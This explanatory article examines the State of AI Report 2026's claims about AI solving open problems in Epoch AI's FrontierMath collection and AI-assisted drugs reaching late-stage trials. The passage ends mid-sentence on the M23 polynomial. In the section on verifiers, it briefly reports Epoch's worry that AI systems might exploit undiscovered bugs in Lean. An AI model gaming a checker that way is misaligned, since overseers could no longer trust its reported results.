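# AI in mathematics and drug discovery in the State of AI Report 2026

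## What does the State of AI Report 2026 say about mathematics and drug discovery?

The State of AI Report is a yearly review of artificial intelligence, released as a long slide deck that is free to download. Nathan Benaich writes it, and Air Street Capital, the venture capital firm he founded, publishes it. According to Benaich's *State of AI Report* reference page, Ian Hogarth co-wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022, and Benaich has been the sole author since. Each edition covers the year's research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with predictions that Benaich grades a year later.

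The ninth edition, the State of AI Report 2026, came out on 8 October 2026, according to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* page. A companion website rearranges its 244 slides under nine topics, and Benaich's launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), sums up the main stories. In the essay's science passage, Benaich claims that AI is solving mathematical problems that professional researchers had failed to solve, and that drugs discovered with the help of AI have reached the last stage of human trials.

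The website gives the most prominence to drug discovery. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary by a Korean community of users of the PyTorch machine-learning software, lists a one-line message and a headline figure for each topic. For "AI for Science", the message is that AI-assisted drug discovery is reaching Phase 3, and the figure is two drugs in trials that are recruiting patients.

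### Nine solved problems

An open problem is a mathematical question that no one has answered. A few are famous and centuries old, but most are known only to specialists in their area. They vary enormously in difficulty. A problem can stay open because many good mathematicians have failed to solve it, or because hardly anyone has tried.

To settle a mathematical question, a mathematician usually writes a proof, an argument in which every step follows from axioms, earlier steps or results that others have already proved. Other specialists then read it, and a journal sends the paper to referees, who may need months. Written proofs leave out steps that an expert can fill in, which keeps them readable, but an error can go unnoticed in an omitted step that every reader assumed was correct.

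Lean is a formal language that removes gaps in proofs by having a computer check every step. A person or an AI system writes the statement and its proof in Lean, and a small core program tests each inference against fixed rules of logic. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. This takes far less reading than checking a whole proof.

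Some problems are solved by finding an object instead of a proof, and these solutions can be even easier to check. One example is a 2025 AI result on multiplying matrices, which here are square grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the versions that score best, reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, an essay on the State of AI Report's website, describes this as the first improvement in that setting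 in 56 years.

Although the 48 products were hard to find, a computer can easily check them by expanding the formulas and comparing the result with the 16 entries the answer should have. A program that does this kind of check automatically is called a verifier.

The essay's only evidence on mathematics is Benaich's statement that Epoch AI's collection of open problems "records nine solutions, four autonomous and five through human-AI collaboration". Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and the collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is its list of unsolved research problems. In the four autonomous solutions, an AI system found the answer without mathematical guidance from people. In the other five, which Epoch labels "human + AI", people directed the AI, and Epoch believes the AI was instrumental.

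The count is a factual claim that anyone can check against Epoch's list. In the sentence before it, Benaich interprets the count to mean that AI is solving problems that "resisted professional researchers". That seems reasonable, although "resisted" can describe a problem that experts attacked for decades or one that a few people looked at briefly. Benaich doesn't name the nine problems or say how long the list is, so readers can't tell from the essay how hard those problems were or what share of the list AI has solved.

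Elsewhere in the essay, he argues that open problems are worth looking at because AI models are approaching the maximum scores within months on benchmarks in mathematics, scientific reasoning and coding that were meant to challenge them for years. Unlike ordinary benchmark questions, open problems have no known answers, so a correct solution is new knowledge as well as a test score.

### From better predictions to late-stage trials

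The second claim concerns early drug discovery. A drug project usually begins with a target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug will act on. Researchers then look for something that binds to the target and changes what it does. This can be a small chemical, which patients can often swallow as a pill, or a large protein such as an antibody, which is usually injected. The researchers make candidates, test them in cells and animals, and discard most of them. AI can help choose the target, design the molecule, or both, and the term "AI-assisted drug" covers all three cases.

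Benaich writes that better predictions of molecular interactions "are improving which designs reach laboratory testing". Making and testing a molecule takes time and money, so if a model can predict which designs will bind to the target, the laboratory can skip many of the bad ones. He gives no figure and cites no study for this in the essay, but says he is seeing it "first hand within my portfolio company, Profluent", which builds AI models for designing proteins such as gene editors. Even if he is right about which designs reach the laboratory, a molecule can bind well to its target and still do nothing for the patient, for instance because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought.

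Benaich, an investor, considers it "good news for entrepreneurs in biotech" that companies can now earn money around drug discovery without owning drugs. For example, Tempus licenses cancer data to help develop AI models with AstraZeneca and Pathos, and GSK has a five-year agreement with Noetik that includes annual fees for access to "virtual-cell" models for cancer research. These agreements show that large drug companies will pay for data and models, which is some evidence that they expect to benefit, but the agreements don't yet provide evidence about the drugs themselves.

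The last science claim is about human trials. ProMarket describes Phase 1 as the first time a small group of people receives the drug, to check that it is safe. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug has any effect in patients. Companies often split it into a small early trial, Phase 2a, and a larger one, Phase 2b, that helps them choose a dose. Phase 3 is the large confirmatory trial, the last stage before a regulator decides on approval. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion and attributes most of it to clinical trials and failures in them, so faster discovery reduces only the smaller part of the cost unless it also makes trials succeed more often.

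Two features of a trial matter for judging any claim about a drug. The first is the endpoint, the measurement by which the trial's planners will judge the drug. They have to choose it in advance because a measurement can look good by luck alone. Suppose a trial of a useless drug records 20 independent measurements, each with the customary 5% chance of looking like a success by accident. At least one will look like a success in about 64% of such trials (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), and researchers who could pick their endpoint afterwards could choose that one.

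The other feature is the placebo, a treatment that looks like the drug but lacks its active ingredient. In a typical late-stage trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who receives which. Patients get better or worse for many reasons, so the drug's results mean little without a comparison. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs, a common measurement is forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that patients on placebo in one trial lost an average of 20.3 millilitres of this capacity in 12 weeks. Without that figure, researchers could not have told that a drug that only kept capacity stable was doing some good.

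Benaich's claim is that AI-assisted drug discovery "is finally reaching late-stage clinical development". He names three drugs:

- GB-0895, from Generate:Biomedicines, for severe asthma, is recruiting in Phase 3.
- Rentosertib, from Insilico, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is recruiting in Phase 3.
- ENV-294, from Enveda, for eczema and asthma, is entering Phase 2b.

Neither of the first two drugs had completed a Phase 3 trial when the report came out, because their trials were still enrolling patients. Benaich reports progress through the trial stages and hints at investors' long wait only with the word "finally." He adds that human trials are "of course the ultimate test" and will determine whether the medicines are safe and effective.

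The final deck is a more reliable source for ENV-294's trial phase than the companion website. PyTorchKR found that some of the website's charts, including the one showing this drug's phase, are older than the deck.

Benaich's chart counts medicines by the type of company that developed them. Its caption refers to medicines from "AI-first drug discovery companies", and two of these medicines are in Phase 3. The chart could include a drug from such a company even if AI did little of the work on it, but would leave out a drug that an old pharmaceutical firm designed with a great deal of AI. A different definition could therefore give a different number.

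### The author's interests

Benaich has a PhD in cancer research and computational biology, which makes him better qualified than most commentators to judge the science. He has also invested in AI companies since 2013, so he profits if they do well. His firm, Air Street Capital, invests between $500,000 and $10 million in each company it backs, including biotech companies.

Profluent is one of those companies. Benaich praises it in the science passage and discloses that it is in his portfolio. He also discloses four other investments in the robotics passage. He mentions no stake in Generate:Biomedicines, Insilico or Enveda.

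The report's website calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. That independence is valuable but limited, since Benaich invests in AI and biotech start-ups and has a stake in how readers see those industries. His stake matters little for the nine solutions or the two Phase 3 trials, which outsiders can check. It matters more for the choice of what to include and for the claim about molecular predictions, where his main support is a company he partly owns.

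PyTorchKR warns that the report contains a good deal of first-person opinion from an investor, and marks those passages as the author's views. It also credits the companion website for caution, because nearly every paragraph there has a note on what the numbers do not measure.

### The prediction of an AI discovery

Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025*, the eighth edition, had made the bolder prediction that open-ended agents would "make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end" within twelve months. Agents are AI systems that use tools to work towards a goal over many steps. "End-to-end" meant everything from the hypothesis through experiments and revisions to the finished paper.

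The website essay on scientific discovery, which predates the grading, explained what would count. The AI system had to drive the work at every stage. People could set the broad field and provide physical access to a laboratory, but could not "quietly supply the central idea". The best evidence would be that independent scientists had reproduced the result, experts had validated it, or a serious journal or conference had accepted it with the AI's role disclosed.

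AlphaEvolve's matrix result fell just short of this standard. It was real and a machine could verify it, but people had chosen the problem, written the program that scored the attempts, and decided that the answer mattered. Much the same is true of the nine solutions in Epoch's collection, since somebody had stated each problem and Epoch had judged it worth listing. Even the four autonomous solutions answered questions that people had posed, so they would probably fall just short too. They are no less valuable as mathematics, because answering other people's questions is a large part of a mathematician's work.

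The State of AI Report's 2026 scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), rates the prediction "Partial". It lists three systems with reported discoveries: Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine, Gemini Co-Scientist, and a system from Edison Scientific. Scientists did not broadly agree that the discoveries were significant.

A partial is supposed to mean that a forecast had the right direction but failed a specific condition. The grade looks a little generous here, because Benaich and his team mention only the dispute over significance and leave open whether any of the three systems had driven the whole process. The earlier essay had placed Google's AI co-scientist, apparently the same system or its predecessor, among the tools that work inside a process led by people. Benaich and his team grade their own forecasts, and in the State of AI Report (2026) audit they advise readers to treat partials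 "with appropriate suspicion".

The advice applies especially to the 2025 forecasts. Of the ten, two were hits, three were misses and five were partials, out of only 13 partials since 2018. The forecasts had looked rather safe when they appeared. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) that they "mostly seem like matters of course".

The 2020 report predicted that a leading AI drug-discovery start-up would go public or sell for more than $1 billion. This came true in 2021, when Recursion and Exscientia both listed their shares. The 2018 report predicted that the first drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive results in trials within a year. That forecast was graded "Did not happen", and it remains the only graded forecast in the series about whether such a drug works in patients. None of the nine new forecasts for 2027 is about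 a drug trial or a mathematical problem.

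## Which nine open problems does the report count as solved?

Benaich doesn't name the nine problems, but they very probably include these three. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and -1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Another was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23. The third was to explicitly describe a much larger group of symmetries, the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory.

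The total also depends on how Epoch treats work that people and AI did together. Epoch changed its rule on 16 September 2026, three weeks before the report came out. Under the old rule, Epoch would have credited AI with four solutions.

### How the collection works

Epoch began the collection in January 2026 with a pilot of 14 problems. AI systems had already solved a few open problems by then, but it was hard to say whether those problems were significant or how hard people had tried to solve them, according to the pilot's announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. So Epoch chose the problems and rated their importance before anyone solved them. Because the list is fixed, it also includes the problems AI fails to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes it as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, since news of a solved problem doesn't show how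 many similar problems AI has failed to solve. The collection had grown to 50 problems by 31 July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Working mathematicians propose the problems, often from their own research. An editorial board of three mathematicians then reviews the proposals: Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. There are exceptions, such as the M23 problem, which Epoch's own staff contributed.

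Each problem belongs to one of four tiers, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines roughly as follows. The examples come from the pilot.

- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme treats it as a priority. One example asks for networks that would improve a bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.
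- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good, though few people outside the subfield would pay attention. One example asks for a family of geometric surfaces with as many singular points as one likes.
- Major advance: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. The M23 problem is in this tier.
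- Breakthrough: a typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and the result could be among the best of the year. One example asks for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can come undone when one strand passes through another once.

Every problem must meet at least the lowest tier to be included, so at least two teams should have worked on it. This makes Benaich's phrase "resisted professional researchers" somewhat more specific. Contributors to the pilot guessed that anywhere from 2–4 to 50–100 mathematicians had seriously attempted their problems. They also guessed that the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need anywhere from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years to have a 50% chance of success, although they warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

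Every problem also needs a verifier, which can exist even when nobody knows the answer. In the Hadamard problem, for example, the grid has 668 rows and 668 columns, and any two rows must agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but it can't feasibly find such a grid by trying every possibility, because the number of ways to fill in the grid has more than 134,000 digits.

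Other verifiers give strong evidence but not proof. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test them all. The verifier instead runs the proposed method on selected numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. For the 2-adic problem, the verifier tests the proposed description against a selection of finite groups, so a wrong description could in principle pass.

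Epoch tests each verifier on easier variants with known solutions and reviews the code, but some verifiers have still proved inadequate. On 31 July it removed two problems because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was the knot problem, the pilot's example of a possible breakthrough.

Epoch chose verifiers over Lean, the obvious alternative, partly because some problems are hard to state in Lean, and partly because it wanted to test mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs. It also worried that AI systems might exploit undiscovered bugs in Lean. Using verifiers limits the collection to problems whose answers a program can check, mostly specific objects and algorithms, which leaves out a great deal of important mathematics.

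It also contains problems that nobody will ever solve as stated, because the object either doesn't exist or is too big for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 5 of the 50 (10%) and probably fewer than 20 (40%) are unsolvable.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Epoch tests the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of their release. As of July 2026, each model gets four runs at every problem, with a budget of one million output tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per run. The model can run programs and search the web, and it condenses its earlier work when it runs short of space. If a verifier accepts an answer, Epoch notes this on the problem's page, but it adds the solution to the headline chart only after a mathematician confirms it. Epoch then retires the problem, because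 a later model could look up the answer.

People outside Epoch can also submit solutions. Outsiders sent in the first solutions to the 2-adic and Hadamard problems, and they chose which model to use and how much effort to spend. The nine solved problems are therefore a record of what anyone has managed with AI, and can't serve as a test score for any one model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a separate test in which all models attempt the same open problems under the same conditions.

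Epoch AI funds the open problems with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and from selling access to the verifiers. Any company can buy access, and Epoch spends the proceeds on new problems, since its main cost is paying mathematicians to write them. Epoch says OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor, and shares with them the right to publish the solution. OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath, an earlier set of hard questions with known answers, but Epoch alone owns the open problems.

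The verifiers give OpenAI a real advantage because it can check thousands of attempts automatically, while everyone else has to email a solution to Epoch. But this advantage doesn't seem to have been decisive. Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, produced the first solution to the 2-adic problem and is credited alongside three people for the Hadamard matrix. Anyone with modest programming skills could also write their own verifier for the matrix.

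### The solved problems

The table lists the three problems that are likely among the nine, and one earlier solution that Epoch no longer counts. A dash marks a detail missing from Epoch's announcement of the solution.

| Problem | Proposed by | Tier | AI system | People | Date (2026) | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers by generators and relations | David Roe | Solid result | Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.5 Pro | David Roe, David Turturean | 9 June (first answer) | Solved by AI |
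| Find a Hadamard matrix of order 668 | — | — | Claude | Team of three, reported by an Anthropic researcher | 12 August (marked as solved) | Solved by AI, provisionally |
| Find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 | Epoch staff | Major advance | — | Xiaoyu Huang, Bjorn Poonen and four others | 8 August (paper) | Solved by humans; probably human + AI since 16 September |
| Build large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that avoid a certain property | Will Brian | Moderately interesting | GPT-5.4 Pro | Kevin Barreto, Liam Price | March | Solved by AI; problem removed on 31 July |

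The 2-adic problem has the best-documented history. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2*, Roe, who had proposed the problem, got an answer from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Two weeks later Turturean sent in another, from GPT-5.5 Pro running in software he had designed. The verifier accepted both. In early July Epoch still called them only likely to be correct, because passing this verifier does not prove an answer correct. Roe and Turturean have since written up the solution, and Epoch lists the problem as solved by AI.

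The M23 result completed a much older project. The 26 "sporadic" groups are collections of symmetries that fit into none of the regular families. Huang, Jackson and colleagues write in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* that researchers matched 25 of them with suitable polynomials between 1984 and 1989. Only M23 remained, and it stayed open for another 37 years. Weisstein's *Inverse Galois Problem* dates the paper to 8 August 2026, and Epoch marked the problem as solved three days later.

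Epoch counted three problems solved by AI on 31 July, and the Hadamard matrix became the fourth on 12 August. These are probably Benaich's four autonomous solutions, and one of the three counted in July is very likely the 2-adic problem. His five collaborations are probably mostly problems that Epoch had first marked as solved by humans, including M23. Epoch's list of changes doesn't name the other two autonomous solutions or the other four collaborations. It records only that "several" problems received the new label, and each problem's own page gives its status.

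The hypergraph problem was the first that AI solved, but it is probably not among the nine. Epoch removed it from the collection on 31 July, having decided in hindsight that it was never notable enough to include. Brian, who had proposed the problem, called the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting", according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could all solve it at least some of the time when Epoch later tested them.

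Epoch had removed another problem on 5 March because it had concluded that no solution would be worth publishing in its own right. It had an AI-generated solution to that problem, which people later extended. If both problems had stayed, the count might have reached eleven.

These removals lower AI's total rather than inflate it, but they weaken the collection's main attraction, which is that mathematicians rate the problems in advance. A problem can look less impressive once several models have solved it. Epoch says it chose the lower tier in doubtful cases because it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved", but it went further than a downgrade when it removed the hypergraph problem altogether.

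### Four solutions or nine?

Until 16 September 2026, Epoch labelled each solved problem as solved by AI if AI had found the result autonomously, and as solved by humans otherwise.

M23 fitted neither label well. Epoch's assessment in August relied heavily on the authors' accounts of their work. One author thought that drawing a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning would probably be "practically impossible". Another wrote that the people on the team had made several of the key choices, which were "clearly mathematical judgments". Epoch concluded that AI had not unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and marked the problem as solved by humans.

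By mid-September, Epoch AI had seen several problems solved by people who actively directed an AI system through many rounds of work. It thought these problems would probably have stayed open without AI. Epoch AI introduced the "human + AI" label for such cases and applied it to problems already on the list.

Under the old rule, all five collaborations would count as human solutions, and Benaich's headline number would have been four. Epoch now suggests counting collaborations as AI solutions when a simple choice between human and AI is needed, which gives nine. If M23 is one of the five, that simple count changed it from a human solution to an AI solution in five weeks, although the mathematics was the same. Benaich does give the split, so readers can work out the smaller number.

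The new label describes something real, since calling M23 a human solution gave AI no credit even though the authors could not separate its reasoning from theirs. Epoch had raised the issue in January, before any AI had solved a problem in the collection, so it did not invent the issue later to help AI's score. It warned then that it would need to assess the division of labour in any collaboration, and that a solution would be better evidence of AI's abilities if AI had done more of the conceptual work.

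The label "instrumental" is too broad. It could apply whether AI supplied the main idea or worked out examples from which a person then saw the answer. Mathematicians have long used computers for the second kind of work without crediting the computer with solving the problem. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe a numerical algorithm as essential to their computation. The label also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Epoch has to rely on the people involved, who may misremember who thought of what or have reasons to exaggerate the human or AI contribution, as an AI company does when it benefits from its model getting most of the credit.

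The boundary on the other side is also unclear. In September Epoch described its old standard as a result "obtained completely autonomously", but in August it had asked whether AI contributed the core ideas. These tests differ because a person could spend weeks choosing approaches, running programs and discarding bad attempts without contributing a core idea. The Hadamard solution is one of the four counted as autonomous, although the announcement credited three people alongside Claude. That label was provisional when Epoch announced the solution, and Epoch has said it will revise it if those people turn out to have contributed significantly to the central ideas.

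The four are the better evidence of what AI can do by itself. The five are evidence that mathematicians now use AI to solve some hard problems they might not have solved without it. Of the 50 problems in July, four is 8% and nine is 18%. If between 5 and 20 of the problems have no solution, nine is 20% to 30% of the solvable ones. These shares are approximate, partly because Epoch has since removed at least one more problem, about the coefficients of certain polynomials, because it was no longer confident that there is a counterexample small enough to check.

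### How important are the problems?

In January Epoch encouraged people to report results by tier, for example by saying that AI had solved several moderately interesting problems but made no major advances. The problems that can be matched to a tier already rank higher than those in that example. The 2-adic problem is a solid result that Epoch credits to AI, and M23 is a major advance that people and AI reached together. The total of nine doesn't show these tiers, which matter more than whether the total is eight or ten, because one major advance could be worth more to mathematicians than several moderately interesting results.

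Even so, a "major advance" in this collection is far from being a famous conjecture. The contributor of the M23 problem estimated, in a survey on Epoch AI's page *Inverse Galois*, that about 100 mathematicians knew the problem well and only 5–10 had seriously tried to solve it. The contributor guessed that an expert would need 3–12 months and expected a solution to appear in a strong specialty journal. They also put the chance that the problem was solvable at 95–99%, so the hard part was finding a polynomial that nearly everyone believed existed.

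Roe wrote about the 2-adic problem in Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*. He said that the last major work on such descriptions dated from the 1980s, and that much of the difficulty was that "the answer is likely to be messy". He expected no major new concepts to be necessary and thought this made the problem a good target for AI, which proved correct. The solution fills a gap, since number theorists often have to treat the prime 2 separately, but the problem had probably stayed open partly because few people wanted to do such unpleasant work.

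The editorial board wrote its comments for the July launch, so they concern the collection as a whole. In *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom promises only that the problems are all reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians. He admits this "sounds like a low bar", but doubts that a list could do better when tastes differ so much, even within the board. Litt says he doesn't care for some of the problems, though he defers to specialists, and that solutions to others would probably introduce important new ideas. He adds that some answers may already be implicit in the literature.

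Romik is the most enthusiastic of the three. He argues that any success would credibly demonstrate reasoning comparable to that of professional mathematicians, because the problems were open when the AI attempted them. This argument is persuasive for a problem that many experts had worked hard on, but weaker for one that two small teams had tried and dropped, since AI may have succeeded there mainly by trying for longer.

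Litt's comments on record-breaking problems show why a tier can't settle the matter in advance. To solve some problems, a model must find a larger or better example than the best one known, and it might do so with a new idea or by applying an old method with more computing power. Epoch marks the problem as solved either way, but promises to say so clearly if the AI only found a simple improvement that people had overlooked. Bloom urges readers to study the methods and what experts say about them as well as the scorecard. He expects that the importance of some solutions may take years or decades to become clear.

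## How did AI solve them?

Two of the solutions are documented well enough to follow in detail. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved Will Brian's hypergraph problem, and Epoch credits the solution to AI alone. This problem is probably not among Benaich's nine, but it was the first that AI solved, and the whole conversation with the model is public. Between May and August, six mathematicians working with several AI models found the polynomial for M23.

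The other methods are harder to reconstruct. In *new hadamard matrices*, Nechita could offer only "a rough guess" at how AI found the Hadamard matrix: new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power, and software that kept improving an almost correct matrix until it was exact.

### The hypergraph problem

A hypergraph is a network in which a link can join any number of points, rather than just two. Mathematicians call the points vertices and the links hyperedges, but it is easier to picture them as people and committees, since a committee can have any number of members and a person can sit on several.

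For any selection of committees, we can count the people who sit on exactly one of them. Brian and Larson (2019), in *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, call these people and the selected committees a "partition", and the count is its size. H(n) is the largest number of people for which everyone can sit on at least one committee without any partition having size above n.

H(1) is 1. With two or more people, some selection of committees always gives a count of at least two. If a committee has at least two members, selecting it alone is enough. If every committee has a single member, selecting two committees with different members gives a count of two.

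For n = 2, three people are possible. Ann sits on the first committee, Ben on the second, and Cat on both. Selecting either committee alone gives a count of two people. Selecting both also gives two, because Cat drops out.

The question came from infinite series. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges only because its positive and negative terms offset each other. The sum of its positive terms alone grows without limit. Given several such series, one can ask whether there is a single choice of positions (say the 1st, 4th, 5th and so on) such that adding only the terms at those positions gives plus or minus infinity for every series. Brian had shown that some choice always works for three series, and Nazarov had found four series for which none does. Brian and Larson proved that among any H(n) + 1 series, some choice works for at least n + 1 of them. For example, H(4) is 8, so any nine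 series include five for which a single choice works.

### The old bound

To show that H(n) is large, one has to build a large hypergraph that never breaks the limit. Brian and Larson's lower bound, k(n), starts from k(1) = 1. For larger n, let a be half of n rounded down and b half of n rounded up. Then

k(n) = a + k(a) + k(b).

A simple construction reaches this number. It starts with two groups of committees that share no members, one built for the limit a and the other for b. It then adds new people, a of them, who sit on every committee in both groups. If one committee is selected, the count includes all the new people and at most b others, for a total of at most n. If two or more are selected, the count excludes the new people and includes at most a people from one group and b from the other, which is also at most n.

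The first values are k(2) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, k(3) = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and k(4) = 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Brian and Larson also proved that H(n) is at most n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The table compares k(n) with this upper bound.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old lower bound k(n) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Upper bound, rounded down | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |

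The bounds agree up to n = 4, so those values of H(n) are exact, but the gap between them widens after that. For very large n, the lower bound grows like 0.72 × n ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the upper bound like n ln n, about 39% more.

Mathematicians already had better examples for particular values of n. Epoch AI's easier warm-up problem asked for 64 vertices at n = 20, where k(20) is 60. The open question was whether anyone could beat k(n) by a fixed percentage for every n beyond some point. Epoch asked for a program that takes any n and outputs such a hypergraph, and the improvement had to hold already at n = 15.

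### What GPT-5.4 Pro found

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price prompted GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a construction and a proof. A later project translated the proof into Lean. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, the project's page on the Lean package index Reservoir, lists the main ingredients as "frames" and a "substitution theorem". In outline, a frame sets how several groups of committees share people, and the theorem lets a smaller hypergraph fill each group.

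A small case with three groups shows why this helps. Let n = 6, and let each group be a copy of the Ann, Ben and Cat example, with two committees and three people. That makes nine people. For each pair of groups, add one person who sits on all four of the pair's committees, which makes twelve. Adding two people who sit on all six committees brings the total to 14, one more than the old bound.

No selection counts more than six people:

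- One committee counts two of its group's own people, two people shared with one other group, and the two who sit on everything.
- One committee from each of two groups counts four of the groups' own people. It also counts the two people whom these groups share with the third group.
- One committee from each of the three groups counts two people from each group, and nobody who is shared.
- Selecting both committees in a group never helps. It still counts only two of that group's own people, and it loses everyone the group shares.

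The upper bound for n = 6 is also 14, so this hypergraph is the best possible.

In the old construction, every shared person sits on every committee, so they all stop counting as soon as anyone selects a second committee. With three groups, some shared people still count after a second selection, which uses room under the limit that would otherwise be wasted.

The advantage grows when the construction repeats inside each group. Each level of repetition adds about n/2 shared people in total with two groups, and about n/2 + n/3 with three. Three groups allow fewer levels because n shrinks faster, but the total still rises from about 0.72 × n ln n to 0.76 × n ln n. With ten groups the coefficient is 0.84, and it slowly approaches 1 as the number of groups increases.

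The upper bound also grows like n ln n, so the ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as the number of groups increases. Reservoir credits GPT-5.4 Pro with a lower bound of this strength, from what it calls "Lubell frames". The name apparently refers to David Lubell, who published a famous short proof about families of sets in 1966. Brian and Larson had known H(n) only to within a constant factor, and the AI's proof determines its leading term.

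The numbers don't divide so neatly for most n, so Epoch's condition needed a separate argument. Reservoir describes it as a "finite bootstrap", which apparently means working out a limited set of cases and extending the result to all larger n. The argument gives at least 26/25 of k(n), a 4% improvement, or at least 45 vertices at n = 15, where k(n) is 43.

A larger H(n) shows that a proof using H(n) can't improve much on Brian and Larson's answer to the original question about series, so a stronger theorem will need a different method.

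### Checking the solution

A computer can check a single hypergraph by trying every selection of committees. This is quick for 20 committees, which have only about a million selections. But a computer can't check every n this way, so somebody had to read the general proof.

Brian did so and confirmed it. The Lean version, about 6,300 lines long, now covers the 4% improvement and the stronger bound for large n. It leaves out Brian and Larson's upper bound, which a combinatorics journal published in 2021.

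Brian knew the problem better than almost anyone. According to Epoch AI, he and Larson had tried and failed to solve it in 2019 and several times since. He said that he had wondered whether the AI's approach might be possible, "but it seemed hard to work out". He added that the solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction" and partly mirrors the intricacy of their upper bound. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore made an idea work that an expert had considered but not managed to carry through.

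Other models could do the same. Geby Jaff got a solution from AI shortly after Barreto and Price. Epoch AI then gave six models four attempts each in its own testing software:

| Model | Successful attempts out of four |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

These runs are good evidence that Barreto and Price's prompts didn't contain the key idea, because Epoch's standard prompt contains only a definition of the problem, the old bound and a description of the required program. They also show how quickly AI models became able to solve the problem, since the older models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed every time and their successors succeeded. Epoch didn't check whether the successful models could also write a complete proof for all n, so GPT-5.4 Pro's result is stronger than theirs.

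### The M23 polynomial

The Galois group of a polynomial is the set of ways to rearrange its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them that uses only rational numbers (fractions). The polynomial z³ − 2 has three roots, and all six rearrangements are allowed. The polynomial z³ − 3z + 1 also has three roots, but squaring any one of them and subtracting 2 gives another. Where one root goes therefore determines where the others go, so only three rearrangements are allowed.

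The inverse Galois problem is to find a polynomial with a given Galois group. *Third SAIR competition*, a blog post about the problem, notes that among groups that rearrange up to 23 roots, only M23 was not known to have such a polynomial. M23 contains 10,200,960 of the roughly 26 sextillion possible rearrangements of 23 roots. The group of a typical degree-23 polynomial contains all of them, so a random search for one with group M23 is hopeless.

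Earlier mathematicians had come close. Huang and colleagues list several attempts since the 1980s that produced M23 only by allowing numbers other than fractions, such as the square root of −23 or −7. In 2013 Noam Elkies computed four suitable polynomials, but their coefficients also belonged to a number system larger than the fractions.

The six authors used a well-known strategy. They looked for a family of polynomials whose coefficients depend on a parameter t, rather than a single polynomial. As t travels around a loop in the complex plane and returns to its starting value, the 23 roots move and return to the same 23 positions, but may have changed places. Loops around a few special values of t generate a group of rearrangements. Mathematicians can choose the rearrangements first, and a classical theorem then guarantees that a matching family exists, although its coefficients may be complicated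 complex numbers.

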